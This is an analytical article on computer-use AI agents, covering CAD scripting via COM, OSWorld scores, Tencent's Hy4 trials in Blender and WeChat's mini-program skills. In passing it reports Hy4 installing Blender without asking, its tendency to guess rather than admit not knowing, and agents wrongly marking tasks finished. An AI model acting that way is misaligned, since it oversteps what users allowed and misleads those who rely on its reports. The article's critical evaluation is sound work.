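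Claude's success rate fell less from the first level to the second than the length of the tasks alone would predict. The whole tasks were about four times as long as the short ones. If every step had the same, independent chance of failing, an agent that completed 45.9 percent of the short tasks would have completed about 4 percent (0.459⁴) of the whole tasks, but Claude completed 24.4 percent. It presumably knew how to do some tasks and not others. This fits the researchers' review of 150 failed runs, in which agents missed buttons but also misunderstood technical terms, could not find features and chose the wrong procedure. Short notes on the relevant chemistry improved the results of all three models tested in ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, and helped more with whole tasks than with single operations.

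Results also varied widely by field, with Claude completing 53.2 percent of the whole tasks in business but 10.7 percent in art and design. The researchers credit the business result mainly to R, which has a simple interface and lets an agent do much of the work by typing a script. Scripting therefore seems to have helped even agents that had only a mouse and keyboard.

In VS Code, GPT-5 completed 26.7 percent of the whole tasks by itself and 73.3 percent when an expert could step in, which took about 48 seconds of the expert's time per task. When the expert could help only if GPT-5 asked, it completed just 33.3 percent, because it rarely asked.

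GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet came out in 2025, so the order of difficulty is likely to last longer than the percentages.

### Replacing the clicks with scripts

The script that checks the Illustrator triangle saves the agent's drawing by calling Illustrator directly through COM instead of using the menus. COM, Microsoft's Component Object Model, is a standard by which a Windows program lets other programs use its contents and functions. A script could also have drawn the triangle through COM, but the agents had no action for calling it.

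In *ComAct*, Ai, Hu and colleagues (2026) present ComActor-9B, an agent that operates a CAD program by writing Python scripts that control it through COM. (Jiaxin Ai is the first author of both studies.) After running a script, the agent receives the program's output or error message together with a screenshot, and either revises the script or declares the job finished. Its input is a hybrid of text and images, but it acts only through scripts and never clicks.

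ComActor-9B started from Qwen3.5-9B, the same open model that Tencent used for UI-Mate-9B, and its training had three stages:

1. It learned from 12,000 examples to turn an instruction into a working script.
2. It learned from 30,000 examples to respond to errors. Some came from its own successful runs. For its failed runs, a stronger model diagnosed the mistake and rewrote the attempt.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning on 2,156 tasks, chosen from those in which an earlier version's script had run but produced the wrong result. The closer the new shape was to the correct one, the higher the reward.

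The success rate on SolidWorks modelling tasks was 52 percent after the first stage, 76 percent after the second and 81 percent after the third.

The researchers also built ComCADBench, a test with 1,000 tasks in the CAD programs SolidWorks, AutoCAD and Inventor. Of these, 400 have one stage, such as modelling a part. The other 600 have several, such as modelling a part and then producing its engineering drawing, and the agent must get every stage right to pass. The table gives the success rates of ComActor-9B and two general models that also wrote COM scripts. "With examples" means that the instruction included a few worked examples.

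| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with examples | ComActor-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D model, SolidWorks | 7% | 36% | 74% | 81% |
| 3D model, Inventor | 21% | 60% | 60% | 89% |
| Assembly, Inventor | 2% | 56% | 55% | 88% |
| 2D sketch, AutoCAD | 33% | 58% | 88% | 86% |
| Model and edit, SolidWorks | 7% | 40% | 77% | 75% |
| Model and edit, Inventor | 15% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
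| Model and drawing, SolidWorks | 0% | 43% | 22% | 61% |
| Model and mass properties, SolidWorks | 6% | 40% | 51% | 58% |
| Model and mass properties, Inventor | 10% | 26% | 34% | 86% |
| Assembly and collision check, Inventor | 0% | 42% | 34% | 80% |

When GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-9B had to work through the screen instead, neither completed a single task. However, they had at most 35 turns, while one of the SolidWorks tasks in *ProSoftArena*, modelling the three parts of a syringe, took an expert 55 steps. Neither model was among the strongest at computer use by July 2026, when the paper came out. Scripts were much better under these limits, but the comparison doesn't show that agents cannot do CAD by clicking.

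ComActor-9B's results are strong, especially for such a small model, but less uniform than the paper suggests. The table shows Claude slightly ahead in two categories, and ComActor-9B at 58 to 75 percent on the SolidWorks chains. This contradicts the text's claims that ComActor-9B led in every category and stayed above 80 percent on chains.

A CAD script can run without errors and still produce the wrong part. When GPT-5 was given examples, 64 percent of its scripts for SolidWorks models ran without errors, but only 36 percent of the models were correct. An agent that stops once its script runs would therefore deliver many incorrect parts.

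The test itself may also let some bad parts through. For 3D models it uses the Chamfer distance. A program samples points on the surfaces of the agent's part and the correct one, measures how far each point is from the nearest point on the other surface, and averages the distances. A part passes if the result is 0.001 or less. During training the researchers first normalised the two sets of points, which usually means scaling the shapes to a common size. If they did so in the test as well, small features hardly count. Take the plate with one hole 10 mm out of place. Almost all of its surface coincides with that of the correct plate, so the average distance is only about 0.013 mm, or 0.00013 of the plate's length. By this estimate the plate would pass, although the customer could not bolt it to anything. (The limit for 2D sketches is so strict that the same mistake would fail.)

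COM also has limits. It is mainly a Windows standard, and it works only with programs whose makers support it. *ComAct* tests it only on CAD software, but suggests it should also work with Office and Adobe programs.

### What Hy4 did in Blender

*ProSoftArena* and *ComAct* did not test Hy4. They appeared in January and July 2026, before Tencent had released even the preview. The public evidence on Hy4's use of professional software consists mostly of journalists' trials in Blender.

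In a hands-on review that 凤凰网 carried on launch day, a tester from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) asked Hy4, running in WorkBuddy, to operate Blender and model a 3D scene of Singapore as a garden city. Hy4 identified the installed version of Blender and checked that the computer was powerful enough. It then delivered a Blender file with a scene of Marina Bay, made up of about 4,550 objects. The file opened normally, and the tester found little to criticise.

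In the Blender trial, Hy4 mainly, and perhaps entirely, wrote scripts. The review describes it working with scripts and mentions no clicks inside Blender, although it introduces the trial as an example of a model that looks at the screen, finds buttons and menus, and moves the mouse. The size of the scene also makes clicking very unlikely. At one click per object and three seconds per click, roughly UI-Mate's pace, 4,550 objects would take nearly four hours, and placing an object normally takes more than one click.

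Hy4 controlled Blender with scripts, using a Python interface that covers nearly everything a person can do in the window. A stock system with no API has no comparable interface, so Hy4 would have to operate it by clicking. The trial is therefore limited evidence of how Hy4 would perform with business software.

The number of objects is also less impressive than it sounds, because a loop can place a thousand copies of one tree. In September, 爱范儿's *GPT-6爆火3D案例被扒出用了现成素材，这次我们真做了一个* (2026) reported that the 2,234 human body parts OpenAI's GPT-6 had supposedly generated in a popular demonstration came from an existing set of expert-made models. GPT-6 had arranged them on a web page. The Singapore review does not say how many of the objects are copies, or whether Hy4 made them all itself.

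The tester reports no rounds of correction on the Singapore scene, although several other projects in the review needed further requests. ifanr writes in its summary that complex workflows still took several rounds. In a second Blender trial, the Zhidongxi reporter asked for a 3D version of Tencent's penguin mascot, which took six rounds. The penguin had to match a picture, which is harder than making a concept scene with no specified tower heights or tree positions.

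Trials of GPT-6 in Blender show a similar divide. 量子位's *GPT-6要“吃掉”3D公司* (2026) shows a convincing house and a hospital corridor, which a user had the model build from a text description alone. But when the outlet gave it a picture of a blond swordsman, the model made the hair a single solid piece and the body a few simple shapes. Meshy, a service that specialises in 3D generation, produced separate strands of hair and layered armour from the same picture. The article is largely about Meshy's commercial success, so the outlet had some reason to choose an example that flattered Meshy. The ifanr article from September likewise found GPT-6's human figures crude and recommended the model for scenes built from blocks, spheres and simple buildings. A script can describe each of these with a few numbers, and a skyline consists largely of such shapes.

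## How well Hy4 operates a computer

There appears to be no published computer-use score for the final Hy4. At launch, Tencent gave results for office work, finance, games and science, but none for a test in which the model operates software. TechNode's report on the release of the weights doesn't include one either.

The gap is a little odd because less than three months earlier, Tencent's researchers had published UI-Mate's results on OSWorld-Verified, the best-known test of this kind. In a Reddit question session covered by Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026), the team behind Hy4 said the model had a lot of room to improve, especially in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The team also said it was not deliberately chasing leaderboards. That may explain the gap, although Tencent published plenty of other scores.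 A disappointing result would also explain it. Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the test.

### How OSWorld checks a task

OSWorld's tasks come from forums, tutorials and people's own work, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. (Epoch AI counts 361 tasks, not 369, probably because it leaves out eight Google Drive tasks that are awkward to set up.)

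Suppose an agent is told to make Chrome send "Do Not Track" requests. The agent finds the setting and switches it on, and the verifier then reads the browser's settings. The verifier checks only the final state, so an agent that changes the setting by command also passes, provided the change is still there at the end.

The test came out in April 2024. In July 2025 its developers fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty and made it possible to run the whole set on Amazon's cloud within an hour. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced the corrected version.

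According to Epoch AI, a near-perfect OSWorld score would mean that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux. That is useful to know about Hy4, but OSWorld does not include WeChat, Chinese approval systems or ERP software, and its tasks cannot cost anyone money.

### The scores Hy4 would have to match

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results as they stood on 7 August. These are some of the highest, all with a limit of 100 steps per task:

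| Model or agent | Developer | Score | Separate coding actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Intelligence Indeed | 90.2% | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0% | no |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Pointer | 83.6% | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 83.4% | no |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 80.7% | no |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | H Company | 80.4% | no |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 75.2% | no |
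| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Alibaba | 73.3% | no |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 73.1% | no |

The list predates the final Hy4 and omits newer models such as GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leading models of late 2026 probably score higher than anything in the table.

A reasonable guess is that Hy4 would score 70 percent or higher. Three Chinese general-purpose models had reached 73 to 75 percent by June, and Tencent's own UI-Mate-27B, a far smaller model, scored 77.0 percent in August. But UI-Mate's training focused entirely on using a screen, unlike Hy4's, so the estimate is uncertain.

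Small differences in the table mean little. The two Claude models differ by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks, and each was tested only once. H Company's Holo3 was tested twice, and its scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

The step limit can matter much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 percent with 15 steps, 58.1 with 50 and 62.9 with 100. The program around the model can also make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 percent by itself and 81.5 percent inside Pointer's agent, which also had coding actions. Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 66.0 to 76.3 percent across agents with the same 100-step limit. A score for Hy4 would therefore need to come with details of the program that ran it, and a result from WorkBuddy might not hold in a company's own set-up.

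### Harder tests and wrong verdicts

The best agents score near 90 percent on the original test, which leaves little room to show improvement. The *OSWorld* project released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, on 26 June 2026. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports 73 percent for Simular's agent Sai and 62.57 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two may not have run under the same conditions.

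Cross takes the 73 percent to mean that roughly three-quarters of such tasks could run without a person, leaving staff to handle the exceptions. That seems too optimistic, because someone still has to find out which tasks failed, and an agent that wrongly marks a task as finished will not report an exception.

Another approach is to score the steps along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether an agent achieved each one. The test draws on more than 67,000 human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld. Part of the difference may come from runs that ended in the right state although the agent missed something on the way. That would be a serious failure in an approval system, where a purchase can look correct in the ERP even though no manager approved it.

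Checkers also mark some successful runs as failures. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five tests of web, business and desktop tasks had marked as failures, and found that 23 (15.3 percent) were marked wrongly. In 16 of these the checker had rejected a valid result, and in the other seven the task was broken. If the same share applied to Claude Opus 5's failures on OSWorld, its score would rise from 83.4 to about 86 percent. But Qian audited only failures, so the number of undeserved passes is unknown, and correcting those would lower the score.

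Among the genuine failures, poor planning and poor checking were more common than misplaced clicks. Better grounding alone would therefore not make Hy4 reliable.

### Tencent's office and finance tests

Tencent evaluated Hy4 on office work in WorkBuddy and reported an average score of 83.18 and a pass rate of 96.15 percent. Hy4 came first among Chinese models in nine of twelve scenarios. The launch announcement does not give the number of tasks, the pass mark or the identity of the judges.

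The percentage itself gives a clue to the number of tasks, since 25 out of 26 is 96.15 percent. If each task counted once, every possible total below 441 is a multiple of 26. With 26 tasks, Hy4 failed one, and a 95 percent confidence interval would allow a true failure rate of almost 20 percent. With 260 tasks and ten failures, the upper limit would be about 7 percent. (None of this holds if Tencent averaged the rate over scenarios or repeated attempts.)

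Even a large test of this kind might provide little evidence about computer use. Tencent lists documents, visual design, 3D scenes and web development among Hy4's uses in WorkBuddy. An agent can make a presentation by running a script that writes the file, without opening PowerPoint. On UI-Mate's long office tasks, which agents had to do on screen, GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 71 percent. Tencent concedes that Hy4 trails the best closed models, so the 96.15 percent probably reflects easier tasks or a lenient pass mark.

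The finance evaluation is better documented. Tencent's model team and its financial technology arm asked 213 professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, to assess answers to 579 real tasks without knowing which model wrote each answer. Hy4 scored 3.04 out of 4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both scored 2.68. *姚顺雨带队近一年，腾讯混元追上来了吗？* (Li Na, 李娜, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), gives the four-point scale. This is decent evidence that Hy4 writes useful financial analysis, at least compared with other open models, but it doesn't show whether Hy4 could enter the figures in an accounting program.

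Tencent also reports in its announcement that Hy4 improved on the preview by 19.1 percent and 9.8 percent on two tests of game development. These numbers are hard to interpret because, as Dotson (2026) points out in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*, Tencent did not release the baselines. An improvement of 19.1 percent could take a score from 20 to 24 or from 70 to 83.

Tencent also reports that Hy4 invents facts less often than the preview did. The announcement says its hallucination rate fell from 12.95 to 7.2 percent, while 凤凰网's launch report, also citing Tencent, gives a fall from 15.76 to 5.45 percent on a search test that Tencent built. Both say that errors from guessing fell from 23.1 to 5.6 percent. The hallucination figures may come from different versions of the test.

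### A lower rank and a habit of guessing

The outside testing company Artificial Analysis gave Hy4 35 points on its intelligence index, against 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the DoNews columnist 数智奔流. That made Tencent second among Chinese labs. Which model is better evidently depends on the tests, since Hy4 is ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the finance evaluation and in Tencent's technical blog, as ifanr summarises it in its review on 凤凰网.

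Hy4's 35 points are its score on an index of nine tests, not the percentage of tasks it completed in any one set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the tests, which cover knowledge work, programming, science and general knowledge but do not include OSWorld. Two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, involve work in a command line, so the index has some bearing on that half of Hy4's computer use, but very little on its ability to find and press a button. On FrontierCode 2.0, the programming test, Hy4 scored 31 percent, the best result for a Chinese model.

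数智奔流 also reports a figure of 89 percent from Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge. This is how often Hy4 gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. For example, if Hy4 got 40 of 100 questions right, it would have answered about 53 of the other 60 wrongly and declined about seven. Tencent's hallucination rates come from a different test, in which the model could search, so the 7.2 percent and the 89 percent do not contradict each other.

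For an agent, this tendency could be more worrying than the lower index. If a purchase form needs a supplier code that the request doesn't contain, an agent that guesses instead of looking it up or asking may enter another supplier's code, and the form will accept it. Artificial Analysis' result comes from questions about remembered facts, whereas an agent can often check what belongs in a field. The result is still a reason to test Hy4 on incomplete forms before trusting it with them.

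### The engine test

Leiphone published the most detailed comparison of Hy4 with another model on 1 December. Li asked Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro to build an interactive website that teaches how a four-cylinder engine works. Both ran in WorkBuddy on a computer with Blender and a browser-control extension already installed. The website had to show pistons, valves and a crankshaft in motion, with controls for speed and angle. Each model then had to open the page in a browser, try the controls and fix any faults.

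Both delivered a working site, and Li describes no human corrections during either run.

| | Hy4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44 min 11 s | 1 h 12 min 39 s |
| Requests to the model | 97 | 106 |
| Tool calls | 96 | 110 |
| Tokens read | 13.92 million | 9.38 million |
| Tokens written | 133,300 | 47,100 |

Leiphone's headline finding, that Hy4 was 28 minutes faster than Kimi, may be due more to faster servers than to greater skill. Hy4 wrote nearly three times as much in much less time, averaging about 50 tokens a second against Kimi's 11, including the time the tools took. WorkBuddy is Tencent's product and may get faster replies from Hy4, Tencent's own model. Each model ran only once, so luck could also account for some of the difference.

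The engine itself looks right. At the starting position on Hy4's page, cylinder 1 is on its power stroke, cylinder 2 on exhaust, cylinder 3 on compression and cylinder 4 on intake. That matches 1-3-4-2, the usual firing order for such an engine.

Hy4 wrote the website as code and operated a program only to check it. When it opened the page, it saw that a legend covered the crankshaft and a hint hid the cylinder numbers, so it rearranged the layout. It also wrote a script that ran 55 checks in the browser, and the final page passed them all. Hy4 chose those checks itself, so they would miss anything it had misunderstood about the task. The layout fix is better evidence, because Hy4 found a real fault by looking at the page.

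Li also recorded Hy4 demonstrating the finished site in Chrome. It pressed play and pause, changed the speed, advanced the engine by half a turn, switched to a cutaway view and highlighted cylinder 3. When the window changed size, a click at fixed coordinates missed its button. WorkBuddy then selected the button as a page element instead, which worked.

Hy4 recovered well, but this was an easy case. A browser gives an agent a list of the buttons on a page, and Hy4 had written this page, including what each button did. A missed click in the engine demonstration also did no harm. An old stock program might not offer a list of buttons, and the agent would then have to take a new screenshot and aim again.

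### Trials with pictures and files

In most other hands-on tests, Hy4 had to produce something. ifanr, which disclosed that it had early access, asked for a realistic 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle and found the result comparable with those of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. 数智奔流 cites a test by the financial newspaper 科创板日报 (STAR Market Daily) in which Hy4 had to download the financial reports of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu since 2020 and compare the companies. The tester thought the result was close to an intern's first draft. 数智奔流 does not explain whether Hy4 clicked through websites to get the reports or fetched the files by command.

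In its own trials, 数智奔流 gave Hy4 one photograph of the inn from a well-known Chinese television comedy and asked it to rebuild the interior in Blender. Blender was not installed on the computer, so Hy4 downloaded a portable copy and continued. The job took 30 minutes. Hy4 got the beams, gallery and lanterns right, but made a staircase with a turn in it straight. When the columnist later asked it to move the counter to the left, Hy4 did so and kept the rest of the room largely as it was. Obtaining the missing program is a practical computer skill, though many companies would not want an agent to install software without asking.

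In a second trial, which was closer to clerical work, 数智奔流 gave Hy4 a picture of the inn crowded with small objects and asked it to number them and list them in a table. Hy4 drew 67 numbered boxes and found details such as a die on the edge of a table and a key ring on a stair post. But some of the numbers in the table did not match the picture. Box 52 held a copper bell and box 53 a vine, but the table listed 52 as a hanging ornament and 53 as a bell. Hy4 had recognised the bell but listed it under the wrong number.

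The columnist also asked for a video of the pelican cycling to the inn, which took two attempts. According to the billing records, a separate model, minimax-video-h3, generated the video. WorkBuddy can call other models, so a trial in WorkBuddy does not always measure Hy4 alone.

Of these trials, only the Zhidongxi reporter's WeChat test had Hy4 work entirely through the screen of a program someone else had written. The test involved only reading, so Hy4 did not have to send a message, fill in a form or change a record.

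## How WeChat's AI operates mini-programs

WeChat has its own scheme for letting Xiaowei, its built-in AI assistant, use mini-programs. It opened the scheme to developers on 8 June 2026, almost five months before the final Hy4 came out. Developers can join in two ways.

Automatic mode takes the developer almost no work. According to GMT8 Press's English version of the announcement, the developer gives consent in the mini-program's management console, and WeChat analyses the pages when the program is submitted for review so that the AI can operate them directly. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 虎嗅's *微信AI这招挺有意思的* (2026), quotes the terms of service as also covering skills that WeChat generates from the mini-program's code. A skill is a packaged operation that the AI can call by name, such as placing an order.

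In development mode, developers write the skills themselves. Examples in *mp-skills*, a guide from CloudBase, Tencent's cloud service for developers, include ordering a latte, booking an appointment and checking a water bill. The first trial partners included the retailer JD, the delivery company Meituan, KFC China and Trip.com, according to *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (Cheng, 2026).

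### From a sentence to an order

In its developer documentation, 腾讯控股 (Tencent Holdings) follows one order through development mode. A user asks for a latte from a shop called WeStore, with less sugar, and the first half of the process goes like this:

1. The AI's server loads the shop's skill, and a language model decides to call a function named confirmOrder.
2. WeChat on the user's phone downloads the code for that function and runs it. The function identifies the user and has the shop's own server create an order.
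3. The order details go back to the model, which tells the phone to show them on a card in the chat.

These steps don't involve taking screenshots or searching for buttons. The functions and cards run in their own environment, separate from the mini-program's ordinary pages.

The AI chooses a skill by reading the developer's description of it. CloudBase's tutorial *手写第一个 AI 技能* shows that a skill contains a text file that explains the service and when to use it, a second file that lists each function's inputs and outputs, and the code for the functions and cards. Tencent also offers templates. The one for drinks covers searching the menu, choosing options, entering an address, ordering and paying, according to 腾讯云开发's *用微信云开发,将你的小程序快速接入微信 AI 生态* (2026).

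The WeStore example is an easy one because the user names the shop. If somebody just asks for a latte, WeChat has to pick among all the shops that sell one, and it had not published its ranking rules by 28 October, according to 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天*. (That article carries a label saying that AI generated its content, so its details deserve some caution where no other source supports them.)

The same article describes rules for writing skills so that the model has to guess as little as possible. For example, a function must receive a drink's code number, not the user's wording. The text it returns should state what has happened, then what to do next. If a function returns only an instruction to show a card, the model may skip the step in which the user confirms the order.

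### Finding the button

A mini-program in automatic mode may have no functions that its developer wrote for the AI, and the latte example doesn't cover that case. The commentator on 虎嗅 uses three research papers from WeChat to explain it, but cites no confirmation from WeChat. In this account, a model called POINTS-GUI-G finds the button, UI-Oceanus predicts what pressing it will do, and DiffSpot checks what changed. The papers still show what WeChat's researchers can do at each stage.

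In the first paper, *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues took an eight-billion-parameter model that was poor at grounding and trained it first on labelled screenshots and then by reinforcement learning.

Most of the screenshots came from public datasets, which use different formats and contain many wrong labels. The researchers converted every position to a scale from 0 to 1. They also ran a separate program that detects buttons and text, and discarded any label that did not sufficiently overlap with something the program had found.

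They then selected for difficulty, partly by measuring how scattered the elements on a screen are. For one part of the measure, they divided the screen into a grid and added up −*p* log *p* over the cells, where *p* is the share of the elements in each cell. For a screen with 16 buttons, the result is 0 if all of them are in one cell and log 16, or about 2.8, if each is in a different cell. To get more hard examples, the researchers had language models write imitations of crowded programs such as VS Code, and piled several windows on top of one another.

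In the reinforcement learning stage, the model gets a reward of 1 if its point falls inside the right box and 0 if it doesn't. This reward is easy to compute and rarely wrong, unlike the verifiers for whole tasks. Image size also mattered a good deal. The researchers had trained on images of at most 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and tested on larger ones. Fixing that mismatch added more than ten points on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screens of professional software.

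The finished model scored 59.9 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro. In the paper's comparison, ByteDance's Seed1.8 scored 73.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 72.7 and MAI-UI-8B, a model of the same size, 65.8, so 虎嗅 is wrong to call the result first in the world. POINTS-GUI-G did come first among models of comparable size on three of the paper's five tests.

The result on phone screens is more relevant to mini-programs. On ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test, the model found 99 percent of text elements and 91 percent of icons on phones. Suppose an order takes six taps on text and two on icons, and any miss makes it fail. If misses were independent and the agent never retried, about 78 percent of orders (0.99⁶ × 0.91²) would succeed.

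These tests measure single clicks, not finished orders, and they cover phones, websites and desktops in general, not mini-programs specifically. Another test, OSWorld-G, has a category for requests the model should refuse because the requested element is missing. An agent needs this ability when an update removes a button, but Zhao and colleagues give no score for their model in that category.

### Predicting what a tap will do

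People usually know roughly what will happen when they press a button, but a model may recognise "Submit" and expect the form to go through even when an empty field will cause an error. In *UI-Oceanus*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), mainly from Peking University and WeChat, tried to teach models to predict the results of such actions.

Over a month, 50 machines tapped elements in real mini-programs more or less at random. They recorded 20.8 million steps, each consisting of an action and the screenshots before and after it. Filtering out repetitive or useless steps, such as taps that changed nothing visible, left 3.4 million. A large language model then described the change in each step using both screenshots, so it did not have to infer the outcome from the action alone.

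The researchers used these descriptions to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model saw the first screenshot and the action, and had to describe the next screen. About 30 percent of the training material was general images and grounding examples, to keep the models from losing other skills. The models then learned to follow instructions from 8,000 examples of navigation.

Nobody has to label the random taps, because the mini-program shows the result of each one. Without the extra training, three small models chose exactly the right action 51.0 percent of the time on average. Learning to predict the next screen raised this to 54.4 percent, but learning to work out which action had led from one screen to the next lowered it to 48.2 percent. The researchers think the second task was too easy and its answers too short to teach much.

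The more important test used 149 instructions in live mini-programs, with people judging whether the agent had succeeded:

| Model and later training | Without prediction training | With it | Extra tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, imitation and single-step practice | 27.5% | 30.9% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, imitation only | 24.2% | 29.5% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with single-step practice | 32.2% | 38.9% | 10 |
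| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with practice on whole tasks as well | 39.6% | 44.3% | 7 |

The gain appears in every row, but a difference of five to ten tasks out of 149 could partly be luck. Even the best agent failed more than half the time.

虎嗅 cites a 21.9 percent improvement, with no preparation, on mini-programs the agent had never seen. This figure, from the second row of the table, is a relative gain from 24.2 to 29.5 percent, or about five more tasks completed in every hundred. "Cold start" is the researchers' name for the first stage of instruction training and does not refer to how unfamiliar the mini-programs were.

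A separate experiment did test unfamiliar mini-programs, and the prediction training carried over to them quite well. A seven-billion-parameter model with the training described the next screen correctly 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 43.1 percent without it and 49.6 percent for a model more than four times as large that also lacked the training. The training carried over much less to Android apps, where it improved the smaller model's score by only 2.6 points and left it well behind the larger model.

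### Noticing what changed

After each tap, the agent has to work out whether the tap had the intended effect. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026), by four researchers at WeChat AI, tested how well models can compare two nearly identical screenshots.

The test uses web pages that a language model rebuilt as self-contained pages. A program took a screenshot of each page, changed one visual property of one element, such as text thickness or the roundness of a button's corners, and took a second screenshot. It kept the pair only if no pixels had changed outside that element. The test has 3,900 such pairs, with 13 kinds of change at three levels of difficulty. Another 500 pairs have no changes and help identify models that report differences even when there are none.

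Thirteen models took the test without any practice. These five found the most changes:

| Model | Changes found | Found among the hardest | False alarms on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 18.2% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 21.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 12.2% | 0.4% |

The number of changed pixels barely affected whether the models noticed a change. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87 percent of the changes that shifted a whole row of elements, but no model found more than 27 percent of changes to a colour gradient. The best model found 70.3 percent of wording changes.

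DiffSpot is only a test, and 虎嗅 is wrong to say that it trains a model to check an agent's work. It contains no mini-programs. Its pages are mostly in English and shaped like a desktop window, and it leaves phone screens to later work. Newer models may do better than the ones tested.

The scores probably exaggerate how hard it is to check an order. Many taps open a new page or a large pop-up, which is much easier to notice than a slightly thicker letter. But a selected cup size may show only as a faint change of colour or outline, and an agent that misses it orders the wrong drink. This hardly matters in development mode, since the function can return the chosen size as text.

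### Confirming and paying

In the documentation's latte example, the user now has a card showing the order and taps "confirm payment". The model calls a second function, payOrder. The shop's server prepares the payment, and WeChat opens its usual payment screen. Afterwards the function checks with the shop's server whether the payment went through, and the model shows the result on another card. In all, the model has chosen twice to call a function and twice to show a card.

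WeChat has since changed the payment step. On 3 July it barred functions of this kind from making 20 specific calls, including the one that opens the payment screen, according to 腾讯控股's changelog. Only a card or a page of the mini-program can now open that screen. The same applies to choosing an address, scanning a code and making a phone call. The changelog contains no explanation, but most of these involve money, personal data or a choice on the screen, so WeChat probably wants the user to be looking when they happen.

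Developers can also mark old cards as expired with a command listed in WeChat's *API 支持列表*. That should help when a card with a "confirm payment" button is still in the chat after the price has changed.

Xiaowei may also hand over to the mini-program earlier. In an example from 钛媒体, a user asks for an Americano with less ice, and Xiaowei opens a mini-program at its confirmation page, where the user can read the order in the shop's own layout before paying.

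### Do the papers describe the real system?

The pipeline described on 虎嗅 is the commentator's inference from WeChat's announcement and the papers' subjects. GMT8 Press's version of the announcement doesn't mention POINTS-GUI-G, UI-Oceanus or DiffSpot, and neither does the documentation's description of how an order is processed. Zhao and colleagues describe their model as a foundation for future work on completing whole tasks, so it doesn't sound like a component already in use.

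The three also don't fit together as the commentator suggests. DiffSpot is a set of test questions, so it can't confirm that a tap worked. UI-Oceanus is a training method that, by design, builds the ability to predict into the agent itself, so no separate model forecasts each page before the agent acts. Only POINTS-GUI-G could be used in a production system roughly as described.

Still, the general idea may well be right. WeChat says its AI operates pages directly in automatic mode, and WeChat staff helped train agents on live mini-programs shortly before that mode opened. Some of this work probably went into the product. But the published success rates, including the 44.3 percent, are for research models, not Xiaowei.

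WeChat may also need to read fewer screenshots than the papers suggest. Because it runs the mini-programs itself, it can get a list of the elements on a page and their positions. The machines in the *UI-Oceanus* study used such a list to decide what to tap. A model like POINTS-GUI-G would then matter mainly where the list is incomplete, for example when a button is a picture without a label.

### Reading the code or reading the screen

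The terms for automatic mode cover both skills generated from code and direct operation of the pages. WeChat hasn't explained how it divides the work between them, and the three papers don't compare them. Some differences follow from how the methods work:

| | Skill written by the developer | Skill derived from the code | Operating the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | one call can replace several taps | similar, if the skill calls a function | a new round for every tap or small group of taps |
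| Coverage | only what the developer has packaged | pages and actions in the submitted code | whatever is visible, one screen at a time |
| After an update | the developer has to revise the skill | WeChat can analyse the new code at review | may cope with a moved button, may misread a new page |

Ordering the latte on screen might take eight taps. Tencent's UI-Mate needs about three seconds per step, so the order would take about 24 seconds, not counting mistakes. A skill could do the same with two function calls and two cards. *騰訊微信測試 AI 助理 Agent 瞄準 14 億用戶生活應用* (何, 2026) reports that, in practice, the early version of Xiaowei took several minutes over some transactions and often needed the user to step in, but it doesn't break down where the time went.

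Reading the code covers pages that a user rarely opens. It can show that a coffee shop's mini-program has a refund form three levels down, which an agent working on screen would have to find. But the menu, prices and "sold out" labels usually come from the shop's server and are not in the submitted code, so an agent needs the live page or live data to know that the oat milk has run out.

WeChat reviews each new version of a mini-program and can derive its skills again at that point. But a shop can change what its server sends at any time without review, for instance by adding a pop-up that offers a discount. A skill derived from the earlier code may not handle the pop-up, while an agent that reads the screen might be able to close it.

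The sensible design therefore uses the code to learn how the mini-program is laid out and the live page to check its current state. This is the same hybrid approach, with skills in place of typed commands.

### The rollout and the model behind it

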